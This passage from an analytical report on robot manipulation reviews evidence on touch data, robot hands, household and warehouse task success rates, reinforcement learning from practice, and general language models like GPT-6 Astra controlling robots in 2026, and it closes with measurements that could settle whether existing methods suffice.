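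*Spark-0* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 1,000 hours of glove recordings. On a benchmark in which the robot had no touch sensors, keeping the touch data in training raised success from 52.5 to 71.7 per cent. On a real two-handed robot with touch sensors, it raised success from 44 to 52 per cent (from 22 to 26 successes in 50 attempts), a difference that could easily be chance. A version with only 100 hours of touch data did no better on the real robot than one with none. No policy in the comparison ever put test tubes into all three slots of a rack.

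Brooks's complaint that nobody records touch is going out of date. The review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) mentions a model trained on 3,000 hours of data from 21 types of sensor. But the robot model Dyna-2 was trained on a million hours of video, about 300 times as much, and a reading from one type of touch sensor may mean something different on another. *TAP-VLA* (2026) notes that the large collections used to train vision-language-action models contain no touch data, and that adding touch as a new kind of input can damage what a model has already learned. It instead draws the forces as arrows on the camera images, which the model can already interpret. Robots succeeded in 78 per cent of trials with the arrows, compared with less than 50 per cent with vision alone.

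The recordings also capture much less than human touch does. The *TouchScale* gloves have 880 sensing points per hand, about a twentieth of the number of receptors in the skin, and they measure only pressure straight into the surface, not the sideways pull on a fingertip when an object begins to slide.

### How good are robot hands?

Accounts of robot hands conflict partly because people judge them by different standards. Brooks, who judges them by factory work, says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and durable enough for real industrial use. The usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. One German company sells more than 1,000 varieties of this gripper.

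Laboratories judge a robot hand by whether it can do a task at all, and the best hands are fairly good by that standard. Zheng and colleagues list the limited abilities of current hands among the obstacles to dexterity, but their own robot, pretrained on video, learned to handle playing cards and a syringe. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that their robot's hand had 22 controllable joints and moved much like a human one. The same pretraining also greatly improved performance on a three-fingered hand. The survey leaves open how well the approach would work on hands that differ more from ours.

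This is the best evidence against the strong form of Brooks's argument, because the robot learned skills that depend on touch from training videos of people's hands. It is weaker evidence against his claim about human-level dexterity, because the robot received credit for partly finished tasks and the tests were too short to show whether its fingers would last through a year of factory shifts.

Touch sensors add another part that can wear out. The Toyota team found that replacing its cheap pads shifted their readings, so a policy trained with one pad may misinterpret the readings from its replacement.

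### Method, data or hand

For the tasks in these experiments, missing data is the obstacle with the most evidence. When researchers added touch but kept the algorithm and the demonstrations the same, success often rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. They used published learning methods, which supports the sufficiency view. Brooks was right that ordinary video leaves out something important, but so far engineers have been able to add it without a full theory of touch.

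The hand explains less of the failure, at least for robots with grippers. The Toyota team recorded 231 demonstrations of the plug task and kept the 202 (87 per cent) that succeeded. The best policy trained on them succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts with the same arm and gripper. Better fingers might help, but the existing ones succeeded far more often in the demonstrations than under the policy.

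Part of that gap may come from the learning method. With both touch and a wrist camera, the robot still failed at the plug half the time. On a USB plug, the "teacher" policy with live touch succeeded in only 5 of 20 attempts. Both policies learned from few demonstrations (50 for the USB plug), so more data or trial-and-error practice might be enough. Nobody has measured how the limit c changes when a real robot gains a sense of touch.

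The most precise results here came from two-fingered grippers, which hold an object still while the arm moves. Turning a match between the fingertips, by contrast, takes several jointed fingers working together. For that kind of work, the durability of the hand could limit robots even if their policies learn to use touch well.

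## Household chores and warehouse work: success rates, new settings and reliability

Household chores and warehouse shifts involve many steps like plugging in a cable. The robot has to get nearly all of them right while its surroundings keep changing.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson announced *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 manual tasks in five groups: doors, laundry, simple tools, fingertip work and wet cleaning. They ranged from wiping a counter with a wet sponge to hanging up a man's dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out. A medal would go to the first general-purpose robot shown in one uncut video doing a task by itself in no more than ten times the time Holson took.

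Holson's list was partly a prediction. Robots could already fold towels, but he thought towels happened to suit the methods of the day, in which a network learned a short activity by copying hundreds of recordings of it. Those robots had no sense of touch, little control over individual fingers and, by his estimate, a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres. He chose tasks that he thought would require more, and wrote that robots would not become truly general until people invented new techniques. He recalled in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half.

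About three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence's robots had done ten of Holson's tasks. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) shows them going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. Scientific American counts 11 tasks because it includes peeling an orange, which the robot did with a tool. Holson's rules forbid tools for that task, so the company doesn't count it. The robot also did an easier version of the key task. It picked the key up from a table, while Holson had wanted to drop a keyring into its hand and have it find the right key without putting the ring down.

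The company used the kind of training that Holson had thought would fall short. Operators recorded demonstrations of each task, usually less than nine hours' worth, and engineers used them to fine-tune a model called π0.6. The robots had no force sensors. Holson thinks their wrist cameras made up for this, since a network can estimate how hard a knife is pressing from how far the bread gives way. Pretraining on other robot tasks was essential. An ordinary vision-language model fine-tuned on the same tasks completed none of them and got 9 per cent of the way through on average, compared with 72 per cent for π0.6.

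This was a clear success for existing methods, but a robot needs only one good attempt to win a medal. The robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average, and Understanding AI reports that they took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Physical Intelligence says it had not tried to maximise the success rate. Holson warned that changing the table, the lighting or the sock might make a robot fail. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but now says they are at least six years away.

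In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, with 15 new tasks. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet and sorting five playing cards while holding them. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them. Figure's robots have since made beds in unfamiliar homes, which is close to one of the bronze tasks, though Holson's version requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows. Several of the new tasks need speed or a strong grip, so they may be harder to learn from slow, teleoperated demonstrations.

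### Which tasks robots can do outside the laboratory

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a wider survey for Epoch AI, gives a better idea of what robots can do than one company's medals. It places each of 14 tasks at one of five stages, based on the best robot for that task, whatever its shape.

| Stage | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
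| Significant limits in the lab | Separate skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
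| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking warehouse items, navigating underwater |

The two tasks in production don't depend on humanoids. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm that picks goods from storage and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind are more than 99 per cent reliable, and possibly 99.9 per cent.

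Robots typically worked 3 to 10 times more slowly than people, though someone who is out all day may not care how long the laundry takes. According to the survey, the main obstacle was transfer to new tasks and settings rather than speed, because most demonstrations showed a robot that engineers had trained for one task in one setting. Physical Intelligence's robot, for instance, turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks.

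Laundry and tidying were the exceptions, as Physical Intelligence's robots had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidied bedrooms that were not in the training data. But nobody had tested how well a kitchen robot handles dried-on food or a nearly full dishwasher.

### Transfer since February 2026

Robots have since become much better at working in unfamiliar places. In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes new to the robots, which tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for robots using a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. This supports Jang's view that recordings of people can teach robots much of what they need, although Figure ran the test itself and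 its robots still failed in 44 per cent of trials.

Average success rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which reported in April 2026 that robots failed about 88 per cent of household tasks. Comparing that result with Figure's 44 per cent would therefore not show how much robots improved between April and September.

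There are also early signs of transfer to new tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that was asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had recorded no demonstrations. It made some false starts and didn't finish, but did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Engineers then used those spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, after which the robot could do the task without a coach. A search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from another kind of robot.

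The same model folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all the laundry recordings it was trained on came from a smaller robot. It succeeded about as often as expert operators did when they first tried the job with those arms. Those operators averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience.

Generalist's GEN-1.5 can learn a short task from one demonstration, and other companies report that their robots can too. Skild says its S1 model can learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. But transfer to a new mechanism remains difficult. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, thinks his company has basically solved the problem of new backgrounds. But he gave Understanding AI the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip. It is unclear whether today's robots could then do the same with a backpack that has buckles.

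Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data, so two steps would increase nine hours of demonstrations to 900. The air fryer result suggests that broad pretraining can sometimes avoid this increase, but it involves only one appliance, and the robot needed coaching.

### Why small errors ruin long chores

Even a chore much shorter than the earlier hundred-action kitchen example needs very reliable steps. A robot that must complete ten independent steps, and can't recover from a failure, finishes about 60 per cent of the time if each step is 95 per cent reliable (0.95¹⁰), and about 99 per cent of the time if each is 99.9 per cent reliable. That improvement requires cutting the failure rate per step from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a factor of 50. If the failure rate falls with more data at the average exponent of 0.276 from Sartor and Thompson's survey,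 this would take 50^(1/0.276), or about 1.4 million, times as much data. Collecting more demonstrations is therefore an impractical way to reach 99.9 per cent reliability per step unless the exponent is much better than average.

Letting the robot recover from mistakes is a much easier way to improve reliability. If it notices each failure and can retry the step once with the same 95 per cent chance of success, only 0.25 per cent of steps fail twice, and it finishes the ten-step chore about 98 per cent of the time. Retrying only works when the mistake can be undone, as when the robot drops a sock rather than an egg.

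Imitation learning is bad at teaching robots to recover from mistakes, because successful demonstrations contain few of them. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation the demonstrations rarely cover, so it is more likely to make a bigger one, which takes it even further from its training data. Roboticists call these compounding errors.

A simple model shows how much recovering from mistakes matters. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in a small fraction ε of its decisions, and a task takes T decisions. If the robot always recovers immediately, it averages about ε × T bad decisions per task. If it never recovers, each mistake also spoils every later decision, and the average rises to about ε × T²/2. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 100 decisions, that is 0.1 bad decisions per task with immediate recovery and about 5 with none.

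Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) says that with imitation alone, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time, but it's very hard to get it to succeed every time.

### Training robots on their own attempts

One remedy is to train the robot on the situations that its own mistakes create. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence does this with a reinforcement learning method called Recap. They start with a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task. They then repeat three steps:

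1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to estimate how much longer the robot will need to finish, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
3. The policy trains on all the attempts, including the bad ones, with a label on each action that marks it as good or bad. When the robot goes to work, the software always asks it for good actions.

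The labels come from a quantity called the advantage, which for a successful attempt is roughly:

advantage = estimated time left before − estimated time left after − time spent

Suppose the second network estimates that a robot making espresso has 200 time steps left. If the estimate is 120 fifty steps later, the advantage is 200 − 120 − 50 = 30, so the robot is ahead of schedule. If the robot instead picks up the coffee holder at a bad angle during those fifty steps and the estimate rises to 400, the advantage is 200 − 400 − 50 = −250. The robot might not fail until it tries to fit the holder into the machine, but the bad grip that caused the failure gets the low score.

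Amin and colleagues tested Recap on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task. Success rates were above 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

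The robots needed surprisingly little practice. For T-shirts and shorts, they made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. For boxes, they made 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with help from an operator. If each of 10,000 chores took 2,000 five-minute attempts, about 190 robots could finish the practice in a year of non-stop work. But with today's method, people would have to judge all 20 million attempts and reset the objects after each one, and the robots might still fail one time in ten.

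Cutting failures from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent would take between six and seven halvings. Amin and colleagues ran only two rounds, so their results don't show whether further practice would keep halving the failures.

Recap fits the sufficiency view fairly well. Vedder described reinforcement learning for robots as the last research task, and Recap does this on real robots without needing an accurate simulation. Its components came from earlier papers, although the combination was new. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did much worse on the same data, but that algorithm is designed to learn from fresh attempts by the current policy, which it didn't have here. As with reasoning models, researchers had to work out how to apply old ideas to a large network, which seems closer to engineering than to a scientific breakthrough.

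Physical Intelligence has since made practice faster by training a small network to adjust the large model's movements without changing the model itself (*Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL*, 2026). The small network can update hundreds of times a second, so it learns from each attempt almost immediately. A robot practised plugging in an ethernet cable for 15 minutes, in a session that took two hours including resets. Afterwards, half its attempts were faster than the fastest human demonstration, which imitation alone would be unlikely to achieve.

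The gains from practice also carry over to a general model. Engineers trained π0.7 on recordings that the specialised robots made while practising. π0.7 matched their success rates at laundry, espresso and boxes, and sometimes worked faster. A company could therefore have robots practise different chores separately, then combine what they learn in one model.

Long chores also require memory, which Jang listed as an unsolved problem in 2021. One of Physical Intelligence's models now has a memory of up to 15 minutes, which works by compressing past observations into text. That is long enough for many single chores but not for an afternoon of housework.

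### Paid work in late 2026

Humanoid makers are selling many more robots, but few of them do useful work. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments quadrupled in 2026 and that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in December 2026 that most of those in factories are there for trials.

The table shows some of the better-documented jobs, with figures from Vedomosti, Understanding AI, ekriti.gr's Greek news report *Αυτό το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ έχει ήδη μετακινήσει 100.000 κιβώτια* and City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*.

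| Robot and site | Job | Reported output |
|---|---|---|
| Agility's Digit, GXO warehouse in Georgia, US | Moving plastic crates and placing them on conveyors | More than 100,000 crates |
| Figure 02, BMW factory in South Carolina | Placing parts in welding fixtures | Contributed to more than 30,000 cars in 11 months |
| Leju's Kuavo, ZhaoFeng bearing factory in China | Loading parts into machines | More than 60,000 parts, success above 98 per cent |
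| Galbot's robot, pharmaceutical warehouse in China | Moving boxes from shelves to a chute | About 40 seconds per box, or half that at newer sites |

These totals are less impressive as daily rates. GXO and Agility signed their commercial agreement in 2024, so 100,000 crates is roughly 100 to 150 a day. One person could probably move that many in an hour or two.

At ZhaoFeng, 15 robots worked for about 1,000 hours in a year. This must be their combined total, because 60,000 parts at 35 to 40 seconds each take only about 600 hours. Each robot therefore averaged less than 70 hours, or under two weeks of full-time work. A skilled person loads a part in about 15 seconds, so a robot would have to run about 20 hours a day to match one person's eight-hour shift, and these robots ran far less than that. A success rate of 98 per cent would also mean that each robot, at full speed, failed about twice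 an hour, and someone would have to deal with those failures.

Few humanoid companies publish how much human help their robots need. Physical Intelligence's customers provide better figures, though their robots aren't full humanoids. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that a robot made by Ultra packed customer orders for a full shift with 96.4 per cent autonomy. If this is a share of time, people controlled it for about 17 minutes in eight hours. Remote staff also help Weave's laundry robots, and adding data from those robots to the model's pretraining halved the number of times staff had to step in per load. This supports Goldberg's argument that working robots can collect the data they need to improve, at least at the job they already do.

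Companies are planning larger fleets. GXO expects to start using Digit at two more warehouses in early 2027. It may also deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Cheaper machines will help, and the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Home robots are further behind. Understanding AI expects the first ones to have limited uses, and some to rely heavily on teleoperation.

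### Narrow jobs and the cost of adding another

All four jobs in the table consist of picking something up and putting it somewhere else. Humanoids also do more delicate work. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses them to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99 per cent reliability at human speed. In June 2026 Figure's newer robot began sorting loose parts for BMW. But Understanding AI points out that companies still choose jobs that vary too much for conventional machines but not too much for today's AI. Output figures also don't show how much of a robot's software is learned, so they are better evidence that customers want such robots than that end-to-end training works.

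Existing methods are therefore starting to produce useful results, but only in narrow jobs. This would be a serious problem for the sufficiency view if each new job continued to take a lot of time and training to set up. ZhaoFeng's robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, but Galbot says its robot needs only five minutes of training for each new product. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting outside companies fine-tune its latest models with their own data. If setup time falls from months to hours, a factory could use the same robot for dozens of narrow jobs.

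That wouldn't be enough for a home, where a robot should be able to handle new saucepans without being retrained. For the kind of humanoid defined in this report, Figure's 56 per cent in unfamiliar homes is a more relevant measure than 98 per cent at a fixed workstation.

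## General language models controlling robots: the jump of September 2026

The robots that fold laundry and make beds run on models trained specially for robots. In September 2026 researchers found that GPT-6 Astra, a language model OpenAI had just released mainly for office work and programming, could also do simple jobs with a robot arm.

### How a general model drives a robot

An engineer connects the model to the robot through a small set of commands. The model receives an instruction, images from the robot's cameras and the position of its gripper. It outputs a target, such as a point three centimetres to the left, or a short program for several movements. Conventional software then works out the joint angles and drives the motors. The model receives new images and uses them to check the result and select the next movement.

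Google tried a simpler version in 2022 with a system called SayCan. Its language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant finding a rag and going to the spill, but other software had to make the robot pick up the rag. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, generating the movements was the harder part. A year later, Google made the first vision-language-action model by taking a model that could already process images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations.

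Such models have since become small and fast. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. GPT-6 Astra probably has trillions of parameters and runs in a data centre. When researchers at Nvidia had it choose movements directly, each reply took 18.56 seconds on average, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). In that time, π0 could produce about 250 seconds of movement.

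A robot controlled this way is not an end-to-end system. OpenAI trained the top-level network on data, but people designed the software below it, which turns targets into motor commands and, in a humanoid, keeps the robot upright. Many robots with vision-language-action models also use a hand-written solver at the lowest level, so for robot arms the two approaches differ in degree. Success with this arrangement therefore supports the sufficiency view only if "existing methods" includes conventional control. It is little evidence about whether one network could learn the whole job.

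*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several arrangements that left different amounts of the work to the network, using the same two-armed robot and underlying controller. In one, Astra wrote a modular program that detected objects, built a three-dimensional scene and planned a path. In another, Astra looked at the images and chose the movements itself. The robot had to put a named object into the correct container in 20 different scenes. It succeeded in 30 per cent of them with the program and in 90 per cent when Astra chose the movements.

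The program was good at finding the right object but almost always failed on oddly shaped ones, such as clamps, because its code didn't allow for them. This is the jam-on-toast problem again, except that an AI now writes the routines. When Astra had to pick from a menu of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in only 25 per cent of scenes, even on an easier version of the test. Twenty scenes is a small sample, but the gap between 30 and 90 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

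### Anthropic's tests in July

General models had been poor at this two months earlier. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from several companies control of a range of robots, most of them simulated. One test used LIBERO, a benchmark of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement of the arm, the model received images and the gripper's force-sensor readings, but never the objects' coordinates.

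The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5 per cent). Understanding Robots reports that MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, scored 86 per cent.

MolmoAct had an advantage in that comparison because LIBERO's tasks were familiar to it. Berman and colleagues made three new tasks from the same kitchen scenes, and MolmoAct could not do any of them. They also let general models supervise MolmoAct by accepting, changing or replacing each movement it proposed. Every supervisor made the results worse on the familiar tasks, but the strongest supervisors completed some of the new ones. The general models were most useful in unfamiliar situations, where specialised models have the most trouble.

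Much of the difficulty was in judging where objects were. The researchers gave the models a small red cross that they could move over the image from the gripper's camera to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. With this tool, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent. Colour-coded depth maps contained similar information but hardly helped, and more time to reason hardly helped most models either.

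Legged robots were harder still. No model got a simulated Unitree G1 to stand up from the floor, even though the simulation paused while the model worked out each command. Without the pause, the robot would have needed about 83 commands a second, but the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each one. The models did better when a ready-made walking policy moved the legs and they only had to steer, but they still lost track of where the robot was. In a test with a real four-legged robot, one model sent the robot towards its target's reflection in a glass door.

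### What Astra could and couldn't do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In tests by Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robots, it succeeded in putting a block into a bowl in 95 per cent of attempts. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched in June, managed 5 per cent at the same task, according to Understanding Robots. This is a better measure of the jump than comparing Astra's 95 per cent with the 5.5 per cent on LIBERO, a different and more varied test.

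A hint of the jump came in August, when Claude Opus 5 put a block into a bowl covered with a piece of paper, a task Generalist had just shown with its own robot model. Opus 5 took seven minutes and the specialised model about seven seconds.

Astra was much worse when parts had to fit. In Robocurve's test with a tight puzzle piece, it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, Astra did very well at tasks that took some thought, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. It briefly had the highest average of any model, but a couple more precision tasks in the set might have put another model first.

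Astra's lead was larger on RoboLab-120, another simulated benchmark, where the best specialised model on the leaderboard had a success rate of 51 per cent. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) measured rates of 57.1 and 69.2 per cent for Astra in two set-ups. The Nvidia team got 74.8 per cent by running Astra in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but each success cost about $36. When Astra chose movements directly, it succeeded 66.3 per cent of the time at about $2 per success, unwire.hk reports.

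Engineers can also combine the two kinds of model. In the Galbot team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra corrected the target and moved the gripper into a good starting position, then Physical Intelligence's π0.5 took over. The pair succeeded at 48 per cent of the RoboDojo tasks the team tried and used about 12 million tokens per attempt, compared with 23 million for Astra alone. When Astra controlled a jointed hand by itself, it had trouble coordinating how several fingers touched one object.

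### The same model with better controls

Much also depends on the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Robocurve gave Astra two sets of control tools and had it stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. The newer tools, developed with Codex, let Astra choose the speed of each movement and send several commands in one reply. Robocurve allowed Astra the same number of replies with each set.

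| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The success rates are rough because each comes from only ten attempts, but the savings in time and cost are large. Standing up three bottles still takes four minutes and costs $12.72, and nobody will pay that for a job a person could do in a few seconds. But software alone cut the cost thirteenfold, which suggests that the first prices were a poor guide to later ones.

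Another way to save time is to use the model only before the task starts. *Robotics Harness Optimization* has a language model write and improve the robot's code, then freezes the code, and reports 70 per cent success with no corrections from a model during the task. An earlier system of this kind called its model up to 66 times per attempt, and its success rate fell from 68 to 24 per cent without repeated calls. Frozen code is fast and engineers can read it, but it has the weakness that Toropov found with the clamps.

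### The humanoid that couldn't load the washing machine

The best test of general models on a whole humanoid is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on 25 November. Nine models wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it had written in practice.

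GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The scores include credit for partial progress. GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts, and Fable 5.2 fully completed 43. The original GPT-6 Astra, less than three months old, scored 46.1 points.

All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse to a goal without moving any packages. The winner also got full marks for playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

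Grasping was the weak point. Laurente-Ticong notes that whenever a model managed to move a box to a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. In an extra test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, despite having information that it was fragile.

Specialised robots have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Figure's robots can control cloth well enough to fold towels in unfamiliar homes, but nobody would expect them to find a checkmate on a chessboard, which was another of the ten tasks. The humanoid test was simulated, and simulators handle cloth and finger contact badly, so some of the failures may have been caused more by the simulation than by the models. Simulation could also have made the navigation scores too high, since a simulated warehouse has no obstacles as confusing as a glass door.

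### Why did Astra improve so much?

Vedder's explanation is that Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind pretrained on first-person recordings of people and on recordings of teleoperated robots. If so, its skill with robots came from robot-like data. But the only source he gives is Robocurve's test of what Astra can do, which doesn't show how OpenAI trained it.

*JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 models controlling robots, by contrast places Astra among general-purpose models that receive no robot training. Nvidia's researchers did not train Astra on robot data either, but they could only work with the model after OpenAI had finished pretraining it, so this doesn't contradict Vedder.

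OpenAI's account somewhat favors general ability as the explanation. When the company dissolved its separate robotics team in November, it told Fortune that its researchers had begun the year expecting video models such as Sora to be the best route to robots. They then found that they could apply general models, including Astra, directly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). That sounds more like a discovery than the result of a plan to teach Astra about robots. But OpenAI didn't say in that statement what was in the training data, and because it was also cutting costs, it had reason to present the closure as a sign of progress.

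There is independent evidence that Astra got better at judging positions. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place to click on a screen, it scored 92.7 per cent, compared with 76.9 for OpenAI's previous model, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*. Astra could also build three-dimensional models of houses and car transmissions. Anthropic had found that helping a model locate objects with a red cross could raise success fivefold, so a model that locates them well by itself ought to be much better with a robot arm.

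Astra also seems good at working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model turned new games into compact sets of logical rules and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

Claude Fable 5's results are hard to square with this explanation. It scored 87.3 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro, not far behind Astra, but got the block into the bowl only 5 per cent of the time. A threshold might explain this, since a gripper that closes two centimetres from a block fails just as surely as one that closes ten centimetres away. Training on robot recordings might also explain it.

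The humanoid results make it less likely that OpenAI had something other labs lacked, though they don't settle the matter. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored higher than the original Astra. Either Anthropic had added similar recordings within a few months, or general improvement was enough. General ability probably explains much of the jump, but how much robot data added is uncertain.

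A third possible cause of the jump on robots is Astra's new reasoning design, called recurrent depth, which lets the network work through a problem repeatedly before it produces an answer. This possibility matters more for the sufficiency view because it would mean the jump took a change in the network and not just more data. In 2018, Google researchers had published a language network that reuses its layers, so the idea was not new. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether recurrent depth made any difference to robots.

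### What this means for forecasts

If Vedder is right, the result supports Jang's view that robots can learn mostly from recordings of people. Adding such recordings to the training data of a very large general model would have taught it to control arms it had probably never seen. The supply of data would still limit progress, and forecasters could still extrapolate from it. But they would have to count the recordings used to train general models, and companies rarely publish those figures.

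If general spatial ability was the cause, transfer reaches much further, from text, pictures and computer screens to physical movement. Robots would then improve whenever language models did, and the 100,000-year gap in robot data would matter much less for deciding what to do and where to move. A curve fitted only to robot data would leave out one of the main sources of progress. It could not have predicted the change from 5 to 95 per cent, because that change required no new demonstrations of the task.

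The gains could also spread quickly. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) points out that a company normally has to build a customised model into each type of robot, while a general model in a data centre could control any robot with an internet connection, without new sensors or chips. He adds that robots controlled this way are still far less capable than dedicated systems, and that hackers might exploit the connection.

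Under either explanation, models still need data on touch and grip. Astra used touch readings well in a simulated tube-insertion task, but only after people had given it the sensor and some expert demonstrations. It failed with the puzzle piece, the dishes and the laundry because it handled physical contact poorly, and ordinary pictures and text hardly describe contact.

Speed is also likely to keep specialised models in use. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University takes OpenAI's reorganisation as a sign that the company no longer regards robotics as a special problem, but he still sees a place for small models that run on the robot's own computer, Infobae reports. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil can't wait for a reply from a data centre when somebody walks into it. General models could help train the smaller ones, and Understanding Robots expects roboticists to use Astra to produce simulations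 and training data. In that case a forecast would need at least two curves, one for general models, which are improving fast, and one for the handling skills that still depend on data from hands and robots.

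## What evidence would tell the two views apart

More recordings, better training methods and general models like GPT-6 Astra all helped robots improve in 2026, so the overall pace of progress can't show whether existing methods are enough. Four narrower measurements would be more informative because the sufficiency and stall views imply different results for each.

| Measurement | If existing methods suffice | If they stall |
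|---|---|---|
| Success on unseen tasks as data grows | Failures keep falling until the robot is reliable enough for the job | Failures level off too early, or fall too slowly to matter |
| Hours of data per new task | Falls to minutes, then to nothing for most tasks | Levels off, or stays high for tasks unlike the earlier ones |
| Human interventions per hour | Keep falling as robots take on more kinds of work | Fall at familiar work and jump whenever the work changes |
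| Cost of the next halving of failures | Stays below what the improvement is worth | Rises above what anyone will pay |

Some of these are easy to measure badly. For instance, the average teaching time looks too short if researchers leave out the tasks a robot never learned. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes setting a success criterion and a time limit in advance, then counting the teacher's time until the robot meets the criterion, or recording the full time limit if it never does. The paper predicts that teaching time will fall along a power law as a robot gains experience, possibly towards a floor, but this is still a hypothesis.

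An average intervention rate can hide hours when robots need much more help than usual. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm what to do at a dark traffic light, and they sent so many at once that the staff fell behind and stopped cars blocked junctions. A company has to employ enough people to cover hours like that, so a low average doesn't mean that its robots need little help.

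### Freeze the method and add only data

The cleanest test would hold the training method fixed while the data and computing grow:

1. The builders publish their training code and their rules for choosing settings, and then stop changing them.
2. They train on several datasets, each containing the smaller ones, and enlarge the network by a rule fixed in advance.
3. After training ends, outsiders choose the tasks, objects and buildings, so the builders can't have collected data to match.
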